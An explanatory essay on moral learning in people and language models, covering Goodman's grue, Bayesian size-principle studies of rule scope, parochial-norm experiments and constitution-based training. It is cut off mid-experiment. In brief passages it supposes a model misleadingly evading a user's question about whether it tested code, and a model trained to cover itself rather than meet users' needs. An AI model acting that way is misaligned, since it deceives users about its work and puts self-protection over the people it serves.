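# Can learning systems infer moral principles rather than surface rules?

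## What it means to learn a principle instead of a rule

Moral learning is learning to judge new conduct from examples of conduct that others approve or condemn. Psychologists study it in children and adults. AI researchers study it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which developers train first to predict text and then to behave as they want. Both groups ask what the learner takes from the examples. A surface rule uses observable features of the examples to reproduce their verdicts without capturing the reason for them. An underlying principle is that reason, and it also applies to cases the learner was never shown.

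Suppose a learner sees a community's verdicts on five acts. The community condemns a child who broke a vase and tells her father the cat did it, a seller who says a crashed car has never been in an accident, and a technician who reports a safety check he did not make. It approves of a pupil who admits to copying her homework and a mechanic who tells a customer that a repair can wait. Both "never state a falsehood" and "do not mislead people who rely on you" fit all five verdicts, because every condemned speaker said something false and misled someone who relied on them, while the approved speakers did neither.

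The rule and the principle lead to different judgments in other cases. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one. John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. Two other cases are a friend who lures someone to a surprise party by promising a quiet dinner, and an actor whose lines include a confession to murder.

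| New case | Under "never state a falsehood" | Under "do not mislead people who rely on you" |
|---|---|---|
| Mary's true but misleading answer | acceptable | wrong |
| The promise of a quiet dinner | wrong | acceptable, if the guest would have agreed to the surprise |
| The actor's confession | wrong | acceptable |

The surprise party is acceptable only if the guest would welcome it, because she relies on her friend and ends up with a false belief. Read literally, the principle makes the party wrong even then. But the reason behind the principle is that people need accurate information to run their own lives, and a guest who would welcome the surprise loses nothing she wanted to keep. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is the AI company Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its Claude models to hold. It includes a similar condition in its definition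 of deception, which covers false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. It handles cases like the actor's by distinguishing sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. A learner who has arrived at the one-line principle therefore still has to understand the reason for it, since one can apply a short formula as mechanically as any rule.

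The surface rule could ban either false statements or statements the speaker believes to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but by chance it is true, so he breaks only the second ban. The traditional definition of lying that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out depends on the speaker's belief, so by that definition he lied. None of the five examples contains an accidental truth, so a learner could not tell from them which ban was meant.

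Children face the same gap. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, which discusses a book that explains moral learning as statistical inference, May (2023) observes that parents tell children not to lie but rarely spell out the exceptions. May thinks children plausibly learn these partly from experience, by seeing that nobody punishes white lies and noticing that being told one does not hurt much.

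### Why examples never fix a single generalization

Each of the three new cases can be acceptable or wrong, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to extend the verdicts, all consistent with the five examples. Mary's answer is wrong in four of them and acceptable in four. With ten unseen cases there are 1,024 extensions, and any given case is wrong in half of them. A learner who gave every extension equal weight would therefore consider every new case equally likely to be acceptable or wrong. More examples would not help, because each example eliminates only the extensions that give that example a different verdict. To do better than chance, a learner has to favour some generalizations over others before seeing the evidence. Machine-learning researchers call this preference an inductive bias, a term that does not imply unfairness.

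The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how hard it is to say which generalizations we should prefer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* recounts, a piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does. A man in this room who is a third son does not support the claim that all men in the room are third sons, although the two inferences have the same grammatical form. Goodman then invented the word "grue" for anything that is either green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations thus support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which make conflicting predictions about any emerald first examined after that date.

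Goodman argued that English speakers need a date to define "grue", but not "green", only because their basic colour words include "green" and "blue". A speaker whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need the date to define "green". The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no test of grammar or meaning picks out the right one.

The same trick works with moral examples. "Say nothing false until the end of 2030, and nothing true after that" fits all five honesty cases, yet nobody would infer it. Goodman explains this by how people have used words in the past. They have often generalized with words like "green", so those words are well entrenched, and when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one in better entrenched words overrides the other. His account describes how people choose between hypotheses without proving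 that they choose well.

Entrenchment rules out the 2030 rule. It helps much less in choosing between "never state a falsehood" and "do not mislead people who rely on you", since both draw on long-established ways of talking about conduct. Goodman called a hypothesis nonprojectible when it and a conflicting hypothesis both have support, no counterexamples, and cases still untested, and neither overrides the other. The five examples leave the learner in roughly that position, so it needs another case, an explanation, or an expectation about what moral rules are usually like to choose between the two rules.

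In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply Goodman's term "projectability" to language models. They use it to mean how well what a model learned from a narrow set of cases carries over to very different cases. They conjecture that an ethical outlook, even a good one, will project poorly if the text a model first learned from did not give the model a robust representation of that outlook. If so, that initial text would matter in somewhat the way entrenched vocabulary matters for Goodman.

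### Bayes' rule

Many cognitive scientists express a learner's bias and evidence as probabilities and combine them with Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data. The prior, P(h), is the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before seeing the data, and it expresses the learner's bias. The likelihood, P(d | h), is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Dividing by P(d), the overall probability of the data across all the hypotheses, makes the hypotheses' final probabilities add up to 1.

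Say a learner gives 0.6 to the falsehood rule and 0.4 to the misleading principle, and then hears the community condemn Mary. Allowing for the odd stray judgment, suppose that condemnation has a probability of 0.9 under the principle and 0.1 under the rule. The principle scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the rule 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the new probability of the principle is 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86. One case on which the hypotheses disagree has more than doubled it. A hundred cases that are equally likely under both would have left it at 0.4. (Hypotheses that agree about every verdict so far can still differ in likelihood if one covers fewer possible cases, an effect known as the size principle.)

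### Matching, stating and being guided

"The learner has the principle" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

A learner who follows the falsehood rule matches the community's verdicts on all five original cases. A high rate of agreement is therefore evidence that someone has learned the principle only if the test includes cases like Mary's, where the rule and the principle give different answers.

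People can recite a principle and ignore it, and many honest people would struggle to put theirs into words. Askell and colleagues write that they care less about Claude's ethical theorizing than about its practice, because many people with little interest in moral theory handle real situations wisely. Language models can easily state principles, since the text they learned from is full of them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded models' explanations of their answers to moral dilemmas by stage of moral development, and found remarkably little variation with model size, design or prompt style. It proposes that this is "moral ventriloquism", in which training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that leads people to it. The uniformity fits this hypothesis but does not show what produced the answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*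 (2026) cites more direct evidence of a gap between stating principles and applying them, a 2024 paper by Nunes and colleagues which found that models' concrete judgments do not match their abstract principles.

Finally, the principle may guide what the learner does. One can test this by changing the morally relevant consideration and keeping everything else the same. For example, the same false sentence could be addressed to a customer who needs the truth or to a theatre audience, and a learner guided by the principle will treat the two cases differently. The learner's own conduct matters as well as its judgments of others. A model might condemn Mary in a quiz but then, when a user asks whether it tested some code, evade the question by replying truthfully that the code is well structured. Researchers use the term "moral competence" for giving morally appropriate outputs because of the morally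 relevant considerations.

### How developers train language models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads a very large body of text and learns to predict each next word, or fragment of a word, from what came before. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly after each batch of predictions. The text includes confessions, swindles, sermons and etiquette columns. Del Pinal and colleagues set out to test the hypothesis that the model learns in this way to simulate many different characters and points of view, and that later training mostly brings out and refines one of them. If so, much of a model's bias about honesty is in place before any developer shows it an example of honest conduct.

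Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples or rewards to shape a model's behaviour. When developers fine-tune on demonstrations, each example pairs a prompt with the response they want, and the model learns to predict that response. Like each of the five verdicts above, a demonstration contains the right behaviour but may not contain the reason for it.

In reward-based fine-tuning, the model writes answers, a person, another model or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *MoralReason* (2025) applies this method to moral decisions, using a dataset built on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios. The training samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's score with the group's. The score rewards a decision that agrees with a chosen ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, and written reasoning that follows the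 framework. The reasoning score directly rewards stating a principle, but it rewards being guided by one only to the extent that the written reasoning determines the decision.

The constitution-based method starts from the principles themselves. A constitution, in this setting, is a written statement of the values and principles a developer wants a model to follow. Bai and colleagues published the method in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI, and Del Pinal and colleagues illustrate it with a user who asks whether it is better to steal from a convenience store in the morning or at night:

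1. A model with training in helpfulness only answers the question, with advice about foot traffic and security cameras.
2. A model working from the constitution criticises that answer and revises it. In the example the revision is a refusal, which calls the theft illegal and unwise.
3. The developer pairs the original question with the revised answer and fine-tunes a model on such pairs.

The critic and the student can be the same model, but Del Pinal and colleagues used a critic with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with about 7 billion. They trained the student on 1,000 samples, half of them safety prompts with revised answers and half ordinary helpful exchanges.

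In the last step, the student model is trained only on questions and revised answers, without the constitution or the critique. Unless those answers include the reasons behind them, the model is again learning from demonstrations alone, and a rule like "refuse when the question mentions stealing" may fit them as well as any principle in the constitution.

Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles. The new one explains the reasons for them, because Anthropic believes that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways to use good judgment in novel situations. The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, offers no data to support this view. Anthropic also now uses the constitution more widely. According to the announcement, Claude draws on it to write training material that helps later models understand it, relevant conversations, and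 responses in line with its values, and to rank possible responses.

Askell and colleagues warn that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it an unintended principle. Suppose a developer trains Claude to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when that does not serve the person. Askell and colleagues think Claude might conclude that it cares more about "covering myself" than about meeting the person's needs. Claude would then have gone beyond the surface rule to an explanation for it, but not one the developer had in mind. The same training examples can fit several principles, just as they can fit several rules.

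### Whose principle it is

For human and machine learners alike, the underlying principle is the one that best explains the judgments of a community or a developer, even if it doesn't fit every judgment. Goodman described how logicians adjust rules and intuitions to each other, giving up an intuition that clashes with a trusted rule and amending a rule that clashes with a firmer intuition. John Rawls later named this procedure reflective equilibrium. One can treat a community's stray verdicts the same way.

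Successfully learning a principle doesn't show that the principle is morally correct, because learners in different places can successfully learn different principles about honesty. When Jacobo tells his wife that her new dress looks good but privately thinks it ugly, many people would call it a harmless white lie. Askell and colleagues do not want Claude to tell even lies of that kind. People also disagree about Mary. Saul reports in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* that many people, including philosophers, find it natural to think that merely misleading someone is morally better than lying, while others consider this preference deeply misguided. A learner whose community prefers misleading to lying ought to judge Mary more leniently than the seller of the crashed car.

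A community can also be wrong. May notes that, on Nichols's theory, a child's evidence is mainly what parents or society deem a violation, which is not necessarily a good guide to ethics. The theory covers bad rules, such as one that forbids stealing only from members of one's own group, and a child can infer such a rule by reasoning well from the available evidence. The same problem arose with Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the criticism that Delphi's makers presented it as a future source of moral judgment, when it represented the opinions of the people in its data. Delphi can correctly predict those workers' verdict on a new case even if the verdict is mistaken.

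## How a few violations fix the scope of a rule

One rule can be more probable than another even when both fit every example a learner has seen. May explains why with a guessing game. A friend on the phone has dice with 6 to 10 sides. She picks one at random, rolls it 12 times, and reports a number below 6 every time. Any of her dice could have produced those rolls, but it would be a strange coincidence if a ten-sided die had never come up 6 or higher.

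A six-sided die lands on any particular number with probability 1/6, and a ten-sided die with probability 1/10. Each reported roll is therefore 10/6, or about 1.67, times as probable with the six-sided die. Over 12 rolls, this ratio compounds to (10/6)^12, or about 459 to 1.

The same reasoning applies to rules. Let |h| be the number of possible violations of a rule h, and suppose that each example is a random draw from those violations. Any particular violation then has probability 1/|h| of turning up, so the likelihood of n independent examples is

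P(d | h) = (1/|h|)^n

if all of them violate h, and 0 if any of them does not. When two rules both fit the examples, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

P(h₁ | d) / P(h₂ | d) = P(h₁) / P(h₂) × (|h₂| / |h₁|)^n

If the second rule has twice as many possible violations as the first, each example doubles the odds in favour of the first, and ten examples multiply them by 1,024. Under the size principle, among hypotheses that fit the examples, the one covering fewer possible cases gains support with each further example. The priors still count, but the formula includes them only once and multiplies by the ratio of sizes once for each example.

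The size principle does not always favor the reason behind a verdict. The rule "do not mislead people who rely on you by saying something false" also fits all five verdicts in the honesty example. It covers fewer cases than either "never state a falsehood" or "do not mislead people who rely on you", so each further example of the same kind makes it more probable relative to both. It also permits Mary's true but misleading answer.

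### Doing and allowing

Many moral rules forbid people to do something but not to let it happen. For example, "Keep your promises" does not require anyone to stop others from breaking theirs. In *Rational rules*, the book May reviewed, the philosopher Shaun Nichols calls such rules act-based. They prohibit people from producing certain consequences but not from allowing them to occur or persist. A consequence-based rule also prohibits allowing them.

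In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) tried to explain where such distinctions come from. One established view traces them to emotion, and another to an innate moral grammar like the grammar Noam Chomsky proposed for language. Nichols and colleagues argued instead that the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words, could lead children to interpret rules more narrowly than a utilitarian would, even when the evidence is scant and ambiguous.

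Littering shows how a few violations can fix a rule's scope. Dropping a wrapper violates both the act-based rule "do not drop litter" and the consequence-based rule "see to it that there is no litter", while walking past someone else's wrapper violates only the second. If nine people walk past each dropped wrapper, there are ten violations of the consequence-based rule for every violation of the act-based rule. A single example of someone condemned for dropping a wrapper then favours the act-based rule by 10 to 1, and three such examples favour it by 1,000 to 1.

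In the experiments in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017), participants saw sample violations of a rule and then judged whether new cases violated it too. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, participants who saw only samples of a person causing a certain outcome extended the rule to similar acts, but not to failures to prevent the outcome. To teach participants that the rule covered omissions, the researchers had to include omissions among the samples. The paper reports that one sample of an agent intentionally causing the outcome was enough for participants to infer an act-based rule.

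Adding omissions to the examples changed people's answers, which is good evidence that they infer a rule's scope from examples. If they ignored omissions out of fixed habit, their answers would have stayed the same. The single-sample result is harder to interpret. One example can strongly favour the narrow rule if the wide rule has many more possible violations, as with the litter. But participants had already learned many other rules, and they would give the same answer if they just expected a new rule to be act-based.

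The theory also assumes that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or should not do. May reports that Nichols draws on a corpus of recorded conversations that suggests this is true. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites a 2008 analysis by Wright and Bartsch of conversations between parents and young children, in which explicit moral instruction was rare and usually took the form of "no!" or "don't!". In *Mothers’ Orientations to Infants’ Moral, Prudential, and Pragmatic Transgressions*, a mother describes how her 21-month-old bit her on the shoulder as she took him out of the bath. She told him "absolutely no biting", as she had many times before, but did not say whether he should also stop other children from biting, which few parents would think to mention.

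Nichols explains other limits on moral rules in the same way. A child might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm knowing that the noise will make the classmate cry. A rule against intended harm covers only the first case, while a rule against foreseen harm covers both. If all the examples involve intended harm, the size principle favours the narrower rule. According to May's summary, Nichols uses this to explain the distinction at the centre of the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is only a foreseen side effect.

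### Four violations on an island

It is hard to count the ways to litter or to leave litter on the ground. Partington and colleagues tested the size principle on a question where participants could see the numbers, namely which people a rule applies to. They call a norm parochial if it applies to some groups and not others. One of their examples comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Other parochial norms are harmless, such as the norm that only cashiers may take money from the register.

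A common explanation of parochial norms is that people are biased to think in groups and automatically treat a group's habits as binding only on its members. If this bias were the full explanation, the size of the group should make no difference, whereas the size principle predicts a large effect.

The researchers recruited 480 adults online and randomly assigned them to one of four versions of an island with about 100 inhabitants. In one version, 20 creatures called Glerks lived alongside 80 called Hibbles, and about 35% of each group wore a ribbon (7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles). A video picked out four Glerks with ribbons and labelled each of them "This is against the rule." Participants then judged five more creatures: a Glerk and a Hibble with ribbons, a Glerk and a Hibble without, and finally a visitor to the island, a spiky purple "Zorg" wearing a ribbon. They wrote down what they thought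 the rule was, then repeated the task with hats. In the other versions, the group that supplied the four violations made up 50%, 80% or 100% of the island's inhabitants.

The first island has 7 possible violations if only Glerks may not wear ribbons, and 35 if nobody may. Four violations, all by Glerks, therefore favour the narrow rule by (35/7)^4, or 625 to 1. This calculation allows the same Glerk to come up twice, but the video showed four different Glerks. Ruling out repeats raises the odds to (35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (7 × 6 × 5 × 4), or 1,496 to 1. Partington and colleagues used the simpler calculation in their model and gave the two rules equal priors.

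| Sampled group's share of the island | Odds for the narrow rule | Model's probability of the wide rule | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Adults' parochial trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 1% | 28% | 54% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% | 45% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% | 43% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 70% | 19% |

The last column shows how often participants applied the rule to another member of the sampled group but to neither the other group nor the visitor. It leaves out the 12% of trials with answers that fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined. Participants' statements of the rule followed the same trend. Across the four islands, 30%, 33%, 50% and 78% of participants wrote a wide rule, such as "No hats allowed".

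So adults' judgments moved in the direction the size principle predicts. However, much of the fall from 54% to 19% comes at the last step, where the proportion was not the only thing that changed. The 100% island had only one group, so participants never saw members of a second group wearing ribbons without being singled out in the video. Among the three islands with two groups, parochial trials fell by 11 percentage points. This drop is statistically reliable, but much smaller than a fall in the odds from 625:1 to 2.4:1 would suggest.

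### The bias towards inclusive rules

On every island, adults applied the rule to the other group more often than the model predicted. Partington and colleagues infer that people have a prior favouring inclusive rules. They suggest that this prior may come from a learned expectation that norms apply broadly by default. Alternatively, people may give extra weight to a wide rule that fits the evidence, as they do to simple explanations.

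Learning anything general requires some such bias. The smallest rule that fits the video is that these four Glerks may not wear ribbons. It has only 4 possible violations, so the size principle favours it over the rule about all Glerks by (7/4)^4, or about 9 to 1. Partington and colleagues quote Xu and Tenenbaum, who pointed out in an earlier paper on word learning that with equal priors the best hypothesis would be one that "calls for no generalization at all". People rarely infer such narrow rules. When Partington and colleagues ran the study with children, only 10 of the 198 rules the children stated covered just certain members of a group.

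But one fixed prior cannot explain the adults' answers. If the 28% on the first island is an average degree of belief in the wide rule, people must have started out favouring that rule by about 243 to 1, because the evidence against it was 625 to 1. The same calculation gives a starting preference of about 10 to 1 on the second island and 2.3 to 1 on the third and fourth. If the four violations are counted as a single piece of evidence, the starting preferences all fall between about 1.2 to 1 and 2.3 to 1. That fits people who lean mildly towards inclusive rules and learn little more from four Glerks in a row than from one.

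Careless answers probably also account for some of the gap. In between 8% and 17% of their judgments, adults did not apply the rule even to another member of the sampled group in the same clothing, and guessing moves every average towards one half.

The study with children used the 20% and 80% islands and had 120 participants, 30 at each age from five to eight. Among seven- and eight-year-olds, 33% of trials were parochial when the violators came from the small group and 18% when they came from the large one. Among five- and six-year-olds, the figures were 8% and 15%. The younger children mostly applied the rule to everyone and showed no sign of using group size in the expected way. These percentages exclude the 22% of trials in which a child did not apply the rule to another member of the sampled group.

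The children's own statements of the rule were somewhat more sensitive to group size. Across all ages, 45% of these statements were parochial on the 20% island and 31% on the 80% island. Partington and colleagues conclude that even the younger children used the statistics when they stated the rule, but they also found that this sensitivity grew with age. The pooled percentages do not show how much the younger children contributed to the difference.

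Five-year-olds can probably reason about samples to some extent. In a 2010 study by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, three- and four-year-olds saw someone take blue flowers from a box that held mostly red circles, and inferred that the person preferred blue flowers. The younger children in the island study may have expected rules to apply to everybody, and four violations by Glerks were not enough to change their minds. The ribbon rule is also a convention, and breaking it hurts nobody. Partington and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that children apply moral norms more broadly than conventional ones, so the results may understate how widely children would apply a rule against hurting people.

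These results also bear on older evidence for group bias. In studies by Roberts and colleagues, children heard that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, and most said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries. Researchers had compared such answers with random chance. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021), in *Is children's norm learning rational?*, argued that this is the wrong standard because evidence about one group makes a parochial rule more probable. Their meta-analysis of 1,369 children aged 4 to 13 found that the children's judgments were suitably sensitive to the evidence. Neither study rules out a group bias in everyday life, where people also choose whom to watch and listen to.

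### How the examples were chosen

The figure of 625 to 1 depends on the four violators being a random draw from everyone who was breaking the rule. Cognitive scientists call this strong sampling. Under weak sampling, someone picks cases without regard to the rule and then says whether each one breaks it.

If an inspector stops islanders at random and the first four happen to be Glerks with ribbons, the learner cannot tell from them which rule is in force. The chance of meeting those four is the same under either rule, and all four break both rules, so the likelihoods are equal and the odds between the rules do not change. The inspector's verdict on the first Hibble with a ribbon would settle which rule is in force, but until then the learner has no evidence about whether the rule covers Hibbles.

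The same thing happens if the inspector visits only the Glerks, because each Glerk with a ribbon then has a 1 in 7 chance of selection under either rule. Even a slight suspicion of this greatly weakens the evidence. If a learner is 90% sure that the violators are a random draw from the whole island, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the presenter was looking only at Glerks, the four violations favour the narrow rule by 1 / (0.9/625 + 0.1), or about 10 to 1. More Glerks cannot raise the odds above 10 to 1 unless they also change the learner's mind about the presenter.

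In the procedure Partington and colleagues describe, participants were not told how the four violators in the video were selected. Participants could reasonably have been unsure about this, which would explain why four examples influenced them little more than one did. The experiment did not vary how the examples were chosen, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from an inclusive prior. A further experiment could do so by showing everyone the same four Glerks and telling half the participants that a computer had picked the four at random from all the rule-breakers.

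*Unspoken Rules* (2018) provides direct evidence that people consider how a teacher chooses examples. Participants who learned only prohibitions tended to infer that anything else was allowed, while those who learned only permissions tended to infer that anything else was forbidden. Both inferences make sense if a helpful teacher mentions the exceptions and leaves the default unsaid. Participants who learned one rule of each kind still tended to assume that a new action was allowed, though less so when it could do harm. In the island experiment, assuming a helpful teacher should have made people more parochial than the model, because a teacher who wanted to convey a ban for everyone would be unlikely to show four Glerks and no Hibbles. People were less parochial than the model, so they probably did not assume that a helpful teacher had chosen the examples in the video.

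Children at home are more like the islander watching the inspector. The mother scolded her son because he had just bitten her, and she would have done so whether the rule was that he must not bite or that he must make sure nobody gets bitten. A toddler can rarely prevent someone else's bite, so his mother rarely has reason to scold him for failing to.

The strength of the evidence from a complaint about an act therefore depends on how often parents with the wider rule would complain about omissions. If half their complaints would concern omissions, ten complaints in a row about acts favour the act-based rule by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. If only one in twenty would, the same ten complaints favour it by (1/0.95)^10, or less than 2 to 1, and a hundred favour it by about 169 to 1. Children hear hundreds of complaints, so the theory could still hold. To test it, one would need to count both the parents'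 complaints and the times children let something bad happen in front of their parents and heard nothing about it.

### Rules with wide scope

May objects that many moral rules people live by are not narrow. Rules about negligence, recklessness and carelessness cover omissions and foreseeable harms. Much everyday wrongdoing is also a failure to act, and May lists unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes, missed apologies and forgotten birthdays. A theory of moral learning has to explain these rules as fully as it explains "do not steal".

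Nichols can reply that people learn a wide rule when they get evidence for one, and the formula supports him. Under a rule that covers only acts, a violation by omission has a likelihood of 0, so one complaint about an omission eliminates that rule. A learner who allows for mistaken complaints may need a second. The wider rule remains possible however many condemned acts the learner sees. In the 2016 experiments, participants did extend a rule to omissions once the samples included some. People complain about unpaid debts and unwashed dishes, so such evidence is available outside the laboratory. The theory predicts that children will give wide scope to exactly the rules for which they hear such complaints, and researchers could also test that with the recorded conversations.

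May's examples also involve obligations, and *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a study of adults and children, points out that learners must draw inferences about obligations as well as permissions and prohibitions. Someone who fails to repay a loan violates a duty by omission, but the duty is only to pay one's own debts. Nobody who hears a complaint about the unpaid loan infers that they must also make sure their neighbours pay their debts. The size principle explains this well, because the rule about one's own debts is the smaller of the two rules that fit the complaint.

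It is less helpful in explaining what May's examples have in common. May describes them as failures to show due care, consideration or respect. A learner who always chose the narrowest rule that fitted would instead learn a list: pay debts, answer emails, wash dishes, apologise. The list covers fewer cases than "show consideration for others", so each new example of a familiar kind favours the list. The learner would then see nothing wrong with forgetting a friend's birthday until someone complained. To infer the underlying principle of consideration, the learner needs a prior that favours one short explanation over a long list, or some idea of what the separate rules are for.

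*Learning social rules* takes up the second possibility. It accepts that narrow generalization makes sense for arbitrary rules, and even for legal ones, but holds that moral rules should not be arbitrary in this way. By the size principle, a child who grows up where only men vote can reasonably infer that only men have the right to vote. Asking what the right is for would show that the restriction is arbitrary, because it is hard to think of a purpose that applies to men and not to women.

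Partington and colleagues describe troubling parochial norms as a "garbage in, garbage out" problem, and suggest giving learners more evidence of inclusive ones. Nichols makes a similar suggestion in his book. May doubts that scope usually widens this way among adults, and points to the rapid change in Americans' attitudes towards gay people. Polls found the change across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so a new generation's upbringing can explain only a small part of it. May thinks a larger factor was that people already loved and respected children, friends and co-workers who then came out as gay. They could not consistently accept a daughter's relationship and condemn other relationships like it, and many resolved the conflict by accepting them all.

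## Learning what kind of rule to expect

Adults may take a new rule to be act-based after a single violation partly because they have learned to expect this from the many rules they already know. Nelson Goodman called this kind of background expectation an overhypothesis.

### Goodman's bags of marbles

Goodman imagined someone emptying several bags from a stack and finding that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. The person then draws one black marble from a new bag. A single marble would normally be weak evidence about the rest of its bag, but the emptied bags support the overhypothesis that every bag in the stack holds marbles of one colour. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that all the marbles in the new bag are black.

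Suppose a learner believes that either every bag of marbles has a single colour, with black and white bags equally common, or every bag is an even mixture of the two. She starts by giving the single-colour hypothesis a probability of 1%. She then draws five marbles from a large bag, and all five match. This would always happen if bags had a single colour, but would happen with probability 2 × (1/2)^5 = 1/16 if they were mixed. Each bag that gives this result therefore multiplies the odds on the single-colour hypothesis by 16.

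| Matching bags seen | Probability that bags have one colour | Probability that a second marble from a new bag is black, if the first was |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 14% | 57% |
| 2 | 72% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 99% |

The black marble from the new bag had a probability of one half under both possibilities, so it did not change the odds between them. She can be nearly certain about the second marble only because of what she saw in the other bags.

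Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, developed a more flexible version. A hierarchical Bayesian model infers particular facts and the general patterns behind them together. In this case the particular facts are the proportions of colours in each bag. The general patterns are β, the share of black marbles across the whole stack, and α, which is small if each bag tends to have one colour and large if the bags all resemble the stack as a whole. For given values of α and β, the probability that a second marble from a new bag is black, if the first was, is

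(1 + αβ) / (1 + α)

If half the marbles in the stack are black, this comes to 0.995 when α is 0.01 and 0.55 when α is 10. The model uses Bayes' rule to infer which values of α and β are plausible given the earlier bags.

People reason in a similar way. In a 1983 study by Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an island tribe, the Barratos. They concluded that most Barratos were brown but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, often explaining that tribes are uniform in colour but not in weight. Kemp and colleagues gave their model 20 members from each of 20 tribes with that pattern. The model could then infer a new tribe's colour almost as well from one brown member as from 20. It needed to see many obese members before it predicted that most of the tribe was obese.

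The model still needs initial expectations about α and β, which Kemp and colleagues specified in advance. They accept that some overhypotheses must be innate, and suggest adding levels to a model until the knowledge at the top is simple or general enough that people could plausibly be born with it.

### Expecting act-based rules

In Goodman's terms, each rule is a bag, and whether it is act-based or consequence-based is its colour. Ayars and Nichols proposed that people expect new rules to be act-based because most of the rules they have learned are. An innate bias would explain the one-example result equally well, so they varied the rules that participants learned beforehand.

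In one study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, and then a new rule. The second group more often took the new rule to forbid letting an outcome happen as well as causing it. In another study, participants who learned three consequence-based rules were more likely to expect another of the same kind than those who learned only one. In a final study, participants saw examples of either act-based laws or strict liability laws, which penalize people even for outcomes they cause by accident. Those who saw strict liability laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

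A simple calculation shows why earlier rules could matter this much. Suppose a learner starts by treating every possible share of consequence-based rules as equally likely. After she learns n rules, all consequence-based, the probability that the next one is also consequence-based is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2/3 after one rule and 4/5 after three. After three act-based rules, it is 1/5. She then sees one person condemned for causing an outcome. The consequence-based rule has twice as many possible violations as the act-based one, so this example doubles the odds that the new rule is act-based. If her three earlier rules were act-based, those odds rise from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1. If they were consequence-based, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to only 1 to 2, and she still thinks the new rule is probably consequence-based.

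But adults come to an experiment with expectations about what rules are like. If someone has learned 100 act-based rules and treats all rules as one group, learning three consequence-based rules raises the probability they assign to the next rule being consequence-based from about 1% to about 4%. Participants who changed their expectations after three rules were probably treating the experiment's rules as a separate group, much as a board-game player expects the rules of one game to resemble each other more than they resemble traffic law. Kemp and colleagues built an extended model that does something similar by sorting categories into kinds, such as objects and substances, and learning a separate overhypothesis for each.

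The studies are therefore good evidence that people can form overhypotheses about rules, but weaker evidence that the everyday bias towards act-based rules arose this way in childhood. Ayars and Nichols say only that it might have. Some of the results could also arise because participants think of omissions more often after seeing three rules about allowing harm than after seeing one. An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same number of examples of omissions, taken from one rule for some and from three for others. If people are learning about rules in general, the examples from three rules should have the larger effect.

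### Acts that no rule mentions

Any list of rules leaves most acts unmentioned, so a learner also needs an assumption about whether those acts are allowed, which philosophers call a closure principle. Under natural liberty, whatever the rules do not forbid is allowed. Under residual prohibition, whatever they do not allow is forbidden. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (2017), Gaus and Nichols asked which principle people assume. In their learning experiments, as in *Unspoken Rules*, people taught prohibitions assumed natural liberty, while people taught permissions assumed residual prohibition.

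In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with children as well as adults and added rules about obligations. The team included both Nichols and John Mikhail, a legal scholar and the best-known defender of the rival theory that moral grammar is innate. Participants heard about a farm with four barns, where older mice teach the rules. Some learned that mice may visit the red and yellow barns, others that mice must not visit them, and others that mice must. Everyone then judged whether a mouse called Marky could visit the green barn. Adults answered on a scale from 1 to 6, and children aged four to six said whether it was okay.

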